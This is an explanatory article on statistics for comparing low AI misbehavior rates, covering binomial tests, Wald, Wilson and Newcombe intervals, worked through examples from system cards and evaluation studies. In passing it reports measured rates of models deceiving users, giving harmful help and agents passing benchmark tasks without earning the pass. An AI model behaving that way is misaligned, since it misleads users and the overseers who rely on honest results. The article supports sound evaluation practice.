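# Comparing two small rates of AI misbehavior: which interval, which test and how many trials

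## What does it mean to say that misbehavior fell from 2% to 1%?

AI developers and outside evaluators measure misbehavior by running a model many times on test prompts or scenarios and counting the runs in which it does something it should not, such as giving harmful help or deceiving a user. When a new version appears, they compare its rate with the old version's. Both rates are often about 2% or lower, so a few runs can decide whether the new version looks better or worse. Statistical tests and confidence intervals are the standard tools for estimating how much of the change could be due to chance.

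Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one underlying model with different safeguards, contains a typical case. Anthropic sent the model single requests touching on suicide and self-harm and reported the share of harmless responses. Subtracting that share from 100% gives a harmful-response rate of 0.33% (± 0.22 percentage points) for the earlier Claude Mythos 5 and 0.70% (± 0.34) for its successor. The rate roughly doubled, yet Anthropic called the two models' overall performance in this area comparable. The table doesn't give the number of prompts or the confidence level for the margins.

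Another table in the same card shows a fall of about one percentage point, from 1.46% (± 0.14) for Claude Opus 5 to 0.47% (± 0.08) for the newer Fable 5.1. These are the rates of harmful responses to harmful requests across 16 policy areas in the consumer product claude.ai, and the table again gives no prompt counts. The doubling could well be luck, but this fall almost certainly isn't. To see why, we need a model of how counts vary from one experiment to the next.

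### Observed and true rates

A trial is one run of a model on one prompt or scenario, which a grader then scores as misbehavior or not. The usual model treats trials as independent, each with the same fixed probability $p$ of misbehavior, like flips of a very lopsided coin. (If evaluators draw a fresh prompt at random for every trial, $p$ is the average over the whole pool of prompts.) The number of misbehaviors $X$ in $n$ trials then follows the binomial distribution:

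$$P(X = k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each of $n$ independent trials has the same probability $p$ of misbehavior, the number of trials with misbehavior, $X$, has mean $np$ and standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. The probability $p$ is the true rate, which we can't observe directly, and the fraction $X/n$ is the observed rate. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) makes the same distinction for benchmark scores, between the average over the questions in the test and the theoretical average over all possible questions, and argues that the theoretical average is the one worth knowing.

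Even the true rate depends on both the model and how evaluators elicit, score and sample its behavior, as Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. In a comparison of Opus 5 with Fable 5.1, the newer model did better in claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. Without any system prompt it did worse, giving harmful responses 5.33% of the time against 3.66%. Scoring rules also affect the rate. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 acts deceptively at about half the rate of OpenAI's earlier model o3, averaged over 24 test environments. Its figures are slightly lower than the ones Apollo Research first reported because Apollo had adopted a stricter measure of covert action in one environment. A fall from 2% to 1% is therefore meaningful only if evaluators tested and graded both versions the same way. Shared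 prompts and grader errors complicate the statistical model further, but the simple version comes first.

Suppose, then, that evaluators run 1,000 trials of version A, the older model, and 1,000 of version B, the newer one, with these results:

| | Misbehavior | No misbehavior | Trials | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Version B | 10 | 990 | 1,000 | 1% |
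| Both | 30 | 1,970 | 2,000 | 1.5% |

We write $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the true rates. The observed difference is one percentage point, though one could also report a ratio or an odds ratio. If $p_B$ is exactly 1%, version B's count of misbehaviors in 1000 trials has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 3.1$. Only about one repeat of the experiment in eight would give exactly 10 misbehaviors, and about 96% of repeats would give between 4 and 16. If $p_A$ is 2%, version A's count has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4.4. The likely ranges of the two counts overlap, so two models with the same true rate could plausibly produce the table above.

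### Testing for a difference

Developers often describe a change as "not statistically significant". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) uses that phrase for most of the declines in GPT-5.5's scores on disallowed content, and the accompanying table gives neither trial counts nor intervals. The phrase describes the result of testing a null hypothesis, which here is that the two true rates are equal, $p_A = p_B$.

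If the null hypothesis holds, the best estimate of the common rate pools both versions: 30 misbehaviors in 2,000 trials, or 1.5%. The standard error of the difference, meaning the standard deviation it would have over repeated experiments, is then

$$\sqrt{0.015 \times 0.985 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{1000} + \tfrac{1}{1000}\right)} \approx 0.00544,$$

or 0.544 percentage points. The observed difference of one point is 1 / 0.544 = 1.84 standard errors from zero. This calculation is the pooled z-test, and it relies on the difference following a normal (bell-shaped) curve, at least roughly.

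The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A one-sided test counts only results that favor version B, and the normal curve has 3.3% of its area beyond 1.84, so the one-sided p-value is 0.033. A two-sided test also counts equally large differences in the other direction, which doubles the p-value to 0.066. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the same 30 misbehaviors give a significant difference on the one-sided test but not on the two-sided test, so evaluators have to choose the test before they see the data. If they first check which version looks better and then run a one-sided test in that direction, their chance of a false alarm is 10% instead of 5%. A one-sided test for improvement also can't detect that a new version got worse.

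The 0.066 is the probability of seeing data at least this extreme if the two versions were equally bad. Because the calculation assumes that they are equally bad, 0.066 can't be the probability that they are.

Two rates describe how well a test works. The false-alarm rate is how often evaluators using the test would declare a difference when the true rates are equal. With a significance threshold of 0.05 it should be 5%, though it can differ from that when the rates being compared are small. Power is how often evaluators would detect a real difference of a stated size. If the true rates are 2% and 1%, the two-sided pooled z-test with 1,000 trials of each version has power of about 45% by the normal approximation (calculation). Evaluators would miss a real halving about 55% of the time, so a result that is not significant is weak evidence that nothing changed.

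Published test sets are often too small to reliably detect a halving of a low misbehavior rate. Kaur calculated that eight evaluation suites had between 15% and 59% power, the chance of detecting a real difference, for a fall from 1% to 0.5%. Reaching 80% power, a common target, would take about 4,670 prompts for each model.

### Intervals, and how they relate to tests

A p-value answers only whether the data sit comfortably with no difference at all. A confidence interval gives a range of differences that they sit comfortably with. The simplest is the Wald interval: the estimate, plus or minus a multiplier from the normal curve times a standard error, which this time comes from the two observed rates separately:

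$$0.01 \pm 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{1000} + \frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{1000}} \approx 0.01 \pm 0.0106$$

The 95% interval for the fall from A to B runs from −0.06 to 2.06 percentage points. Version B's misbehavior rate might be anywhere from very slightly higher than version A's to about two points lower.

The 95% describes the method used to calculate the interval. If evaluators repeated the whole experiment many times, with 1,000 fresh trials of each version, they would get a different interval each time. Coverage is the share of those intervals that contain the true difference $p_A - p_B$. The actual coverage of a 95% method may be lower or higher than 95%, so it's worth checking when the rates are small.

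One can test any hypothesized difference, such as version A being worse by exactly half a point. The differences that a two-sided test at the 5% level does not reject form a 95% interval. This interval excludes zero exactly when the test of "no difference" gives a p-value below 0.05. In the running example, the interval contains zero and the two-sided p-value is above 0.05. A one-sided test at the 5% level corresponds to a 90% interval, which here runs from 0.11 to 1.89 points and excludes zero, consistent with the one-sided p-value of 0.033.

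A test and a confidence interval are certain to agree on whether a difference is significant only when both come from the same statistic. The pooled z-test and the Wald interval use different standard errors, so they can disagree. With 100 trials of each version and 8 misbehaviors against 2, the 95% Wald interval for the difference runs from 0.02 to 11.98 percentage points, which just excludes zero, while the pooled z-test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.052 (calculation). Whether the difference is reported as significant at the 5% level therefore depends on which method is used.

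A cruder mistake is to compare two separate intervals by eye. *Even More Deception* (2026), a study of language models playing a social deduction game, with 30 games per setting, states the rule correctly: intervals that don't overlap imply a significant difference, but overlapping ones do not rule it out. For that reason, it also reports a test. In the running example, the two versions have Wald intervals of 2% ± 0.87 points and 1% ± 0.62 points. These intervals would stop overlapping only if the observed rates differed by more than the sum of the margins, about 1.5 points. The margin for the difference is only about 1.1 points, because independent errors partly cancel. If version A had misbehaved 22 times instead of 20, its interval would still overlap version B's, yet the two-sided p-value would be 0.03.

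Overlap between intervals misleads even more when the models share test material. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) ran every model on the same 40 scenarios. For one pair of models, the separate intervals looked ambiguous, but the scenario-by-scenario difference was well away from zero.

The same arithmetic resolves most of the puzzle in Anthropic's figures. The rise on suicide and self-harm requests is 0.37 percentage points. If the margins are 95% margins and the models' results are independent, the margin on that rise is $\sqrt{0.22^2 + 0.34^2} \approx 0.40$, so the interval just includes zero. The fall in claude.ai is 0.99 points, with a margin of 0.16. If the reported margins are instead single standard errors, both intervals are about twice as wide, and the interval for the fall still excludes zero.

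### Why small rates are a special case

When misbehavior is rare, the relative precision of a measured rate depends almost entirely on the expected number of misbehaviors, $np$. In a thousand trials at a true rate of 50%, the expected count is 500 with a standard deviation of 16, a relative error of about 3%. At a true rate of 1%, the expected count is 10 with a standard deviation of 3.1, a relative error of about 31%.

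We can see this by working backwards from Anthropic's margins, again reading them as 95% margins from independent trials. The claude.ai figures would then come from about 28,000 trials of each model, with about 410 misbehaviors for Opus 5 and 130 for Fable 5.1. The suicide and self-harm figures would come from about 2,600 and 2,300 trials, more than twice as many as in the running example, but with only about 9 and 16 misbehaviors, so about seven responses would account for the doubled rate. These estimates are rough because they are based on rounded numbers.

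With smaller samples, chance has a larger effect on the result. At a true rate of 1%, 100 trials yield one misbehavior on average, but about 37% of such runs would show none ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). At a true rate of 2%, 13% would still show none. If evaluators gave version A and version B 100 trials each, and their true rates were 2% and 1%, B would tie with A or look worse in 39% of comparisons. With 1,000 trials each, that would happen about 4% of the time (calculation).

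Samples of 100 are common. In *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, Lee (2026) tested how often language models claim to have taken protective actions they cannot take, such as calling the police. Lee ran 100 sessions for each of the 136 pairings of eight models with 17 situations, and 46 pairings produced no such claims. One hundred sessions are ample for detecting the large contrasts Lee was looking for, often between nearly never and nearly always. But a model could score zero with a true rate of 0.1% or 2%, and a later version that also scored zero might be better, worse or the same.

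Kaur calculates how quickly a result with no misbehavior becomes less informative as the rates being compared fall. If a model never misbehaves on 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, that result is nearly 14 times as likely at a true rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so it is strong evidence for the lower rate. When the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the same result is only about 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, which makes it very weak evidence for either. This is because the expected number of misbehaviors at the higher rate has dropped from about five to about 0.5.

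Some published rates are far lower. When OpenAI replayed internal coding work with GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5, it put the rate of misalignment at severity level 3, on a scale from 0 to 4, at 0.01% for both models. At that rate, we would expect ten cases in 100,000 trials, whereas version B produced ten in a thousand. Anything from 0.005% to 0.015% rounds to 0.01%, so the observed rates behind two equal published figures could differ almost threefold.

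## Why do the Wald interval and normal-approximation tests fail near zero?

For one rate, $\hat p = X/n$, the 95% Wald interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

and for the difference between two versions it is

$$\hat p_A - \hat p_B \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_A(1-\hat p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{\hat p_B(1-\hat p_B)}{n_B}}.$$

The second formula gave −0.06 to 2.06 percentage points for the running example. Both formulas rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent trials follows a nearly normal curve. The standard deviation of that curve depends on the unknown true rate $p$, so the formulas substitute the observed rate.

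These formulas are the usual choice in AI evaluation. When language model evaluations include error bars at all, they mostly rely on the central limit theorem (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*). This works well for a benchmark score of 60% on thousands of questions, but it can fail for a misbehavior rate of 1%, for three reasons.

### The standard error depends on the same small count

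When the rate is small, $1-\hat p$ is close to 1, so the Wald interval for the expected number of misbehaviors is roughly $X \pm 1.96\sqrt{X}$, where $X$ is the observed number. Both the center and the width depend on $X$, so a sample that happens to contain too few misbehaviors gives an estimate that is too low and a margin that is too narrow.

Suppose version B's true rate is 1% and evaluators run 1,000 trials, so they expect ten misbehaviors. If they see five, the Wald interval runs from 0.06% to 0.94% and misses the true rate. If they see 15, which is just as far from ten, it runs from 0.75% to 2.25% and contains the true rate (calculation).

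When no trial shows misbehavior, the estimated standard error is zero and the Wald interval shrinks to a single point. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which measures how often AI agents pass benchmark tasks without earning the pass, rejects the Wald interval partly because it would imply certainty when the event merely hadn't happened yet. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) makes the same objection for agents that operate computers, where evaluators may run each task only a few times.

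The Wald interval can also extend below zero. With one, two or three misbehaviors, it does so no matter how large the number of trials is, because 1.96 times the square root of each count is more than the count itself (calculation).

Both symptoms appear in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1. On harmful requests about child safety, sent without a system prompt, the model's harmless-response rate was 99.90% (± 0.15%), a range that extends past 100%. The same table lists several other models at exactly 100%, with no margin. Whatever formula produced these figures, the missing margin does not mean that the true failure rate is known to be zero.

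### The binomial distribution is skewed

A count with a mean of ten can't fall below zero, but it can occasionally reach 20 or more. Its distribution has a longer tail on the right, while the normal curve is symmetric. The usual measure of this asymmetry is the skewness, which for a binomial count is

$$\frac{1-2p}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}.$$

A symmetric distribution has a skewness of zero. At a true rate of 1%, the binomial distribution has a skewness of about 0.31 for 1,000 trials and 0.70 for 200.

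Skewness and the unstable standard error together make the Wald interval fall below the true rate more often than above it. At a true rate of 1% with 1,000 trials, the 95% Wald interval contains the true rate 92.7% of the time. It lies entirely below the true rate in 6.6% of experiments and entirely above it in 0.7%, while an accurate method would miss in about 2.5% on each side (calculation). This is a problem for safety evaluations because evaluators usually care most about the upper limit, the highest rate that is plausible given the data, and the Wald upper limit is too low more than twice as often as it should be.

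### Counts are whole numbers

The Wald interval's coverage can drop suddenly as the number of trials grows, because counts are whole numbers. When the interval for a particular count stops containing the true rate, coverage falls by the whole probability of that count.

In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) show that at a true rate of 0.5%, the coverage of the 95% Wald interval rises to 94.5% at 591 trials, then falls to 79.2% at 592. The whole drop comes from experiments with exactly one misbehavior (calculation). With 591 trials, one misbehavior gives an upper limit of 0.5006%, just above the true rate. With 592, the upper limit is 0.4997%, just below it. About 15% of experiments at this true rate produce exactly one misbehavior, and at 592 trials their intervals no longer contain the true rate.

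Coverage recovers to 94.8% at 953 trials, then drops to 85.2% at 954, where the intervals from experiments with two misbehaviors start to miss the true rate. At a true rate of 1%, the first big drop comes between 295 and 296 trials. An evaluator can't avoid these drops by choosing the number of trials, because where they occur depends on the true rate, which the evaluator doesn't know.

Brown and colleagues attribute most of the coverage error of two-sided intervals to discreteness, with skewness second. For one-sided limits, skewness can matter more.

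### How many trials does a single rate need?

*Simple and Effective Confidence Intervals for Proportions and Differences of Proportions* (Agresti and Caffo, 2000) cites earlier work by Brown and colleagues on how many trials the 95% Wald interval needs before its coverage stays at 94% or more for every larger number of trials. It needs 7,963 trials at a true rate of 1% and 646 at a true rate of 10%. Evaluators would expect about 80 and 65 misbehaviors in that many trials, far more than most safety evaluations produce.

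That standard is strict, because an interval can fail it at a single unlucky sample size. In *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, McGrath and Burke (2021) calculated that, at a true rate of 1%, the Wald interval's coverage was 90.2% with about 680 trials, 92.5% with about 1,500 and 95.2% with about 2,400. They argue for judging an interval by its precision as well as its coverage, and that the Wald interval does about as well as its competitors once the margin of error is no more than half the rate. At a rate of 1%, that means a margin of half a percentage point, which takes about 1,500 trials.

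With too few trials, the Wald interval often misses the true rate. At a true rate of 0.1% with about 600 trials, its coverage is only 45%, because 55% of experiments show no misbehavior and give an interval of zero width.

Bowyer and colleagues consider the normal approximation appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of examples but poor for those with fewer than a few hundred. Their simulations of a single model drew true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so a guideline based on the number of trials is of little use for rare misbehavior, where the expected number of misbehaviors matters more.

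### A large test of A and a small test of B

The problem gets worse when evaluators compare a well-tested old model with a barely tested new one. Suppose version A misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 trials and version B in 0 of 200. The observed rates are 1% and 0%, and the Wald interval for the fall is

$$0.01 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{10{,}000} + \frac{0 \times 1}{200}} \approx 0.01 \pm 0.002,$$

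or 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points (calculation). Taken at face value, this is overwhelming evidence that B is better. But a model with a true rate of 1%, exactly the same as A's observed rate, would show no misbehavior in 200 trials about 13% of the time ($0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$). Even a model with a true rate of 1.5% would do so about 5% of the time.

Version B's estimated standard error is zero, so all the uncertainty in the interval comes from version A, which evaluators tested 50 times as much. If B had misbehaved once, the interval would have run from −0.5 to 1.5 points, with a margin five times as wide.

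The pooled z-test handles the same data much better. With 100 misbehaviors in 10,200 trials, the pooled rate is 0.98% and the standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.0098 \times 0.9902 \times \left(\frac{1}{10{,}000} + \frac{1}{200}\right)} \approx 0.0070,$$

so the observed difference is only 1.42 standard errors from zero, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.155 (calculation). Dividing the difference by the Wald standard error instead gives 10 standard errors and a p-value of around $10^{-23}$. Both methods use a normal approximation on the same data, yet one finds no significant difference and the other finds practical certainty.

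### Pooled and unpooled standard errors

The Wald standard error is unpooled, meaning that it estimates each version's variance from that version's own rate. This makes sense for an interval, which has to allow for the rates to differ. A test of "no difference" assumes a common rate, so it can estimate that rate from the pooled data. The pooled z-test is equivalent to Pearson's chi-squared test, whose statistic is the square of $z$ (3.38 in the running example), so the two tests give the same p-value.

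When both versions have $n$ trials, the choice between the two standard errors hardly matters. Writing $\bar p$ for the pooled rate, we have

$$2\bar p(1-\bar p) = \hat p_A(1-\hat p_A) + \hat p_B(1-\hat p_B) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat p_A-\hat p_B)^2.$$

Dividing the left side by $n$ gives the pooled variance, and dividing the first two terms on the right by $n$ gives the unpooled one. The pooled variance is always at least as large, but the gap is small because the extra term is the square of a small difference. In the running example, the two standard errors are 0.5436 and 0.5431 percentage points. With equal numbers of trials, the two methods lead to different conclusions only for borderline results, such as the earlier example of 8 misbehaviors against 2.

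With unequal numbers of trials, the pooled test avoids the absurd result for 0 of 200, but skewness still affects it. Suppose both true rates are 1%, with 10,000 trials of A and 200 of B. The pooled test gives a false alarm about 4% of the time, which is acceptable, but practically all of these false alarms make B look worse (calculation). We expect two misbehaviors from B, and it can easily have five or six, but it can't have fewer than zero. Even zero wouldn't be a significant improvement unless A's observed rate were at least about 1.9%. The unpooled test gives false alarms about 14% of the time, and nearly all of them make B look better.

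### Why equal numbers of trials help

Subtracting one skewed count from another cancels some of the skewness. The third central moment, the average cubed distance from the mean, measures the asymmetry before one scales it by the spread. For a difference between two independent observed rates, it is

$$\frac{p_A(1-p_A)(1-2p_A)}{n_A^2} - \frac{p_B(1-p_B)(1-2p_B)}{n_B^2}.$$

If the true rates and the numbers of trials are both equal, the two terms cancel exactly and the difference has a symmetric distribution, because each version is equally likely to get an unusually high count. When the rates differ modestly, much of the skewness still cancels. At true rates of 2% and 1% with 1,000 trials each, the skewness is about 0.22 for A's count and 0.31 for B's, but only 0.06 for the difference. With 10,000 trials of A and 200 of B, both at 1%, B's skewness dominates and the difference's skewness is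 about −0.68 (calculation).

For this reason, the requirement of 7,963 trials for an interval on one rate doesn't apply to a comparison with equal numbers of trials. If both true rates are 1.5%, the pooled z-test with 1,000 trials of each version has a false-alarm rate of about 5%, as it should (calculation).

In *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011) found that the Wald interval for a difference contained the true difference too rarely with 10 or 40 trials in each group, and even less often when the group sizes were unequal. If neither version misbehaves in any trial, the interval runs from zero to zero.

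### Four misbehaviors against none

Equal numbers of trials remove the skewness under the null hypothesis, but the normal approximation can still make a result look much more surprising than it is, because counts are whole numbers. Suppose evaluators run 100 trials each of versions A and B, and A misbehaves four times and B never. The pooled z-test gives $z = 2.02$ and a two-sided p-value of 0.043, which is significant at the 5% level. But if the versions were equally likely to misbehave, four misbehaviors in total would all fall on the same version about 12% of the time. This is the p-value from Fisher's exact test, which holds the total fixed.

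Despite this flaw, the pooled z-test produces too few false alarms when both true rates are near zero. With 100 trials per version, it gives a false alarm only about 1.3% of the time if both rates are 1%, and about 4% if both are 2% (calculation). Evaluators get a significant result too easily when there happen to be four misbehaviors in total, but at a true rate of 1%, about 86% of experiments have three or fewer, and then no split between the versions is significant.

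Over many repeated experiments, the test is conservative. But when one group has four misbehaviors and the other has none, the p-value of 0.043 overstates the evidence, at least if one compares that result only with other ways of splitting four misbehaviors between the groups. Statisticians disagree about whether that is the right comparison, and so they give different advice about small samples.

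### The rule of five and two corrections

Textbooks usually handle small counts with a warning. Brown and colleagues found several versions in 11 popular texts. The best known allows the normal approximation when $np$ and $n(1-p)$ are both at least 5, or in some books 10. They show that this rule doesn't make the Wald interval for one rate reliable. Even with a very large number of trials, coverage can be as low as 87.0% when the expected count is at least 5, and 90.5% when it is at least 10. Evaluators also can't check the rule directly, since they don't know $p$.

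The rule works better as a condition for the pooled test. *Analysis of 2x2 contingency tables* (Lydersen, 2018) gives it as Cochran's criterion, under which each of the table's four cells should have an expected count of at least 5, calculated from the pooled rate. With 500 trials of each version and a common true rate of 1%, we expect five misbehaviors from each, and the false-alarm rate is about 4% (calculation). The criterion also excludes the earlier example with unequal groups, because the expected count for version B is only 1.96, even though the 10,200 trials include 100 misbehaviors.

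Methods can disagree even when a table meets the criterion. In Lydersen's table of 27 observations, all four expected counts exceed 6, but Pearson's test gives a p-value of 0.035 without Yates's continuity correction and 0.084 with it.

Yates's correction is meant to allow for counts being whole numbers. It shrinks the observed difference by half a count for each version, or $\tfrac12(1/n_A + 1/n_B)$, before dividing by the standard error. In the running example, this reduces the difference from 1 point to 0.9 and raises the p-value from 0.066 to 0.098. For four misbehaviors against none, the corrected p-value is 0.13, close to the 0.12 from Fisher's test. The correction brings the normal approximation closer to Fisher's test, but the pooled test already gave too few false alarms in that setting, and the correction makes them even rarer. Lydersen lists the corrected test as conservative and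 adds that it still doesn't always keep the false-alarm rate below the chosen significance level. Fagerland and colleagues dismiss the corresponding interval as generally too conservative, even for large samples.

The "N−1" chi-squared test makes a much smaller change. It multiplies Pearson's statistic by $(N-1)/N$, where $N$ is the total number of trials of both versions. This corrects for the fact that $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, calculated from the pooled data, slightly underestimates the true variance on average. Campbell (2007), in *Chi-Squared and Fisher-Irwin Tests of Two-by-Two Tables with Small Sample Recommendations*, recommends this version whenever all expected counts are at least 1, a much looser condition than the rule of five, and a form of Fisher's test otherwise.

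With hundreds of trials, the factor has almost no effect. The table gives the two-sided p-values for the three examples (calculation):

| Misbehaviors, A against B | Smallest expected count | Unpooled z-test | Pooled z-test | N−1 test | Yates's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 1,000 against 10 of 1,000 | 15 | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0.098 |
| 4 of 100 against 0 of 100 | 2 | 0.041 | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.13 |
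| 100 of 10,000 against 0 of 200 | 1.96 | about $10^{-23}$ | 0.155 | 0.155 | 0.29 |

Campbell's threshold therefore matters more to an AI evaluator than the adjustment. Under it, an evaluator could use the N−1 test to compare four misbehaviors against none, where the expected count is 2 for each version, and would get a significant result. Using the test here is defensible if one judges it by its false alarms over all repeated experiments, which are rare, but harder to defend if one wants the p-value to describe the four misbehaviors that actually occurred.

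### When the normal methods are good enough

With equal numbers of trials, the pooled z-test is adequate if the pooled rate implies at least five expected misbehaviors from each version. That takes about 330 trials per version at a pooled rate of 1.5%, and 5,000 at 0.1%. These are the minimums for keeping false alarms near 5%; detecting a halving of the rate takes many more trials.

The running example passes easily, with 15 expected misbehaviors from each version. Its p-value of 0.066 still isn't precise to the last digit, so evaluators shouldn't let the conclusion depend on the choice of formula when a result is this close to the threshold.

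When the groups have unequal numbers of trials, whether the normal approximation is usable depends on the expected count of misbehaviors in the smaller group. The approximation can be misleading even when that count is somewhat above five, because skewness still makes false alarms more common in one direction. The Wald interval for a single rate has dependable coverage only when dozens of misbehaviors are expected. If a version shows no misbehavior, its Wald interval has zero width however many trials were run.

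## How do the Wilson and Newcombe intervals work, and how well do they do?

The Wald interval fails near zero because it calculates its standard error from the observed rate, which may be far below the true rate. The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, instead calculates a standard error for each candidate true rate. Robert Newcombe's 1998 interval combines the Wilson intervals for two rates into one interval for their difference.

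### Deriving the Wilson interval

Suppose we want to know whether a particular true rate $p$ could plausibly have produced the observed rate $\hat p$. If the true rate is $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and we don't have to estimate anything. A score test rejects $p$ when $\hat p$ is more than $z$ of these standard errors away, with $z = 1.96$ for a test at the 5% level. The Wilson interval consists of all the rates that the score test does not reject:

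$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Squaring both sides and collecting terms gives a quadratic inequality in $p$,

$$\left(1+\frac{z^2}{n}\right)p^2 - \left(2\hat p + \frac{z^2}{n}\right)p + \hat p^2 \le 0,$$

which holds between the two roots:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The midpoint of the Wilson interval is the rate we would get after adding $z^2 \approx 3.84$ imaginary trials, half of them with misbehavior, as Agresti and Caffo point out. For version A, with 20 misbehaviors in 1,000 trials, the midpoint is 21.92 / 1,003.84 = 2.18% and the margin is 0.89 percentage points, so the interval runs from 1.30% to 3.07%. For version B, with 10 misbehaviors, it runs from 0.54% to 1.83% (calculation). Both intervals extend further above the observed rate than below it, as they should when the count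 has a long right tail.

If no trial shows misbehavior, then $\hat p = 0$ and the inequality becomes $p^2 \le z^2p(1-p)/n$. Its solutions run from zero to

$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}.$$

With 200 trials, the upper limit is 1.88%. Unlike the Wald interval, this interval doesn't shrink to zero width, because the standard error is positive at any candidate rate above zero.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, asked models to analyze engineering designs, some of them physically impossible, and plotted Wilson intervals for the results. Claude Fable 5.1 rejected none of the six beams loaded 0.03% beyond their collapse load and all six loaded 0.1% beyond it. The Wilson intervals for these counts are 0% to 39% and 61% to 100% (calculation), whereas Wald intervals would have zero width.

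The Wilson interval also has much better coverage than the Wald interval. At a true rate of 1% with 1,000 trials, the Wilson interval contains the true rate whenever the count is between 4 and 16, which happens in 96.4% of experiments. The Wald interval contains it in 92.7%. At a true rate of 0.5% with 592 trials, coverage is 96.9% for the Wilson interval and 79.2% for the Wald interval (calculation).

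When the Wilson interval misses a small rate, it is usually too high. In the example with 1,000 trials, it is entirely above the true rate in 2.6% of experiments and entirely below it in 1.0%. A safety evaluator would normally prefer this to the Wald interval, which tends to be too low when it misses.

The Wilson interval's coverage can fall to about 84% at very low rates. This happens when the expected number of misbehaviors is just under 0.18, because a single misbehavior then produces an interval that lies entirely above the true rate. With 1,000 trials, that corresponds to a true rate of about 0.018% (calculation). An evaluator who needs guaranteed coverage of at least 95% can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is based on exact binomial probabilities. Bowyer and colleagues generally prefer the Wilson interval because the Clopper–Pearson interval is wider than necessary.

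### From two intervals to one difference

Write the Wilson limits as $l_A$ and $u_A$ for version A and $l_B$ and $u_B$ for version B. Newcombe's interval for the fall $p_A - p_B$ runs from

$$(\hat p_A - \hat p_B) - \sqrt{(\hat p_A - l_A)^2 + (u_B - \hat p_B)^2}$$

to

$$(\hat p_A - \hat p_B) + \sqrt{(u_A - \hat p_A)^2 + (\hat p_B - l_B)^2}.$$

The formula pairs each rate's lower limit with the other's upper limit because the fall is A's rate minus B's. The true fall is smaller than the observed fall if A's true rate is below its observed rate and B's is above, so the lower limit for the fall uses the distances from the observed rates to $l_A$ and $u_B$. The true fall is larger in the opposite case, so the upper limit uses the distances to $u_A$ and $l_B$.

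In the running example, the distances for the lower limit are 2.00 − 1.30 = 0.70 points for A and 1.83 − 1.00 = 0.83 points for B. For the upper limit they are 1.07 and 0.46. The interval is therefore

$$1 - \sqrt{0.70^2 + 0.83^2} = -0.09 \quad\text{to}\quad 1 + \sqrt{1.07^2 + 0.46^2} = 2.16$$

percentage points (calculation). Swapping the pairs by mistake would give −0.16 to 2.09. The correct interval is close to the Wald interval of −0.06 to 2.06, which is what we'd expect with equal numbers of trials and a fair number of misbehaviors.

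We square the distances and add them because the variances of independent errors add. Krishnamoorthy and Zhang (2015), in *Approximate and Fiducial Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Two Binomial Proportions*, write the interval in a form that makes this clearer. A Wilson limit lies exactly $z$ standard errors from the observed rate, with the standard error calculated at the limit itself, so $(\hat p_A - l_A)^2 = z^2\, l_A(1-l_A)/n_A$. The lower limit for the fall is then

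$$(\hat p_A - \hat p_B) - z\sqrt{\frac{l_A(1-l_A)}{n_A} + \frac{u_B(1-u_B)}{n_B}}.$$

This is the Wald formula, except that it calculates the variances at the rates that would make the fall small rather than at the observed rates.

The change matters a great deal when version A misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 trials and version B in 0 of 200. The Wilson intervals are 0.82% to 1.21% for A and 0% to 1.88% for B. Newcombe's interval runs from

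$$1 - \sqrt{0.18^2 + 1.88^2} = -0.89 \quad\text{to}\quad 1 + \sqrt{0.21^2 + 0^2} = 1.21$$

points (calculation). The Wald interval for the same data was 0.8 to 1.2. B's small sample now dominates the lower limit, as it should, and B might well be worse than A. The upper limit equals A's own upper limit, because B's rate can't be below zero and the fall can't be larger than the rate it started from. B would need at least 387 trials without a single misbehavior before the interval excluded zero.

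### Why overlapping Wilson intervals don't settle the question

As with Wald intervals, an overlap between two Wilson intervals doesn't rule out a significant difference. Newcombe's formula shows why.

Let $a = \hat p_A - l_A$ and $b = u_B - \hat p_B$. The two Wilson intervals stop overlapping when the observed fall is larger than $a + b$. Newcombe's interval excludes zero when the fall is larger than $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, which is smaller than $a+b$ when $a$ and $b$ are both positive.

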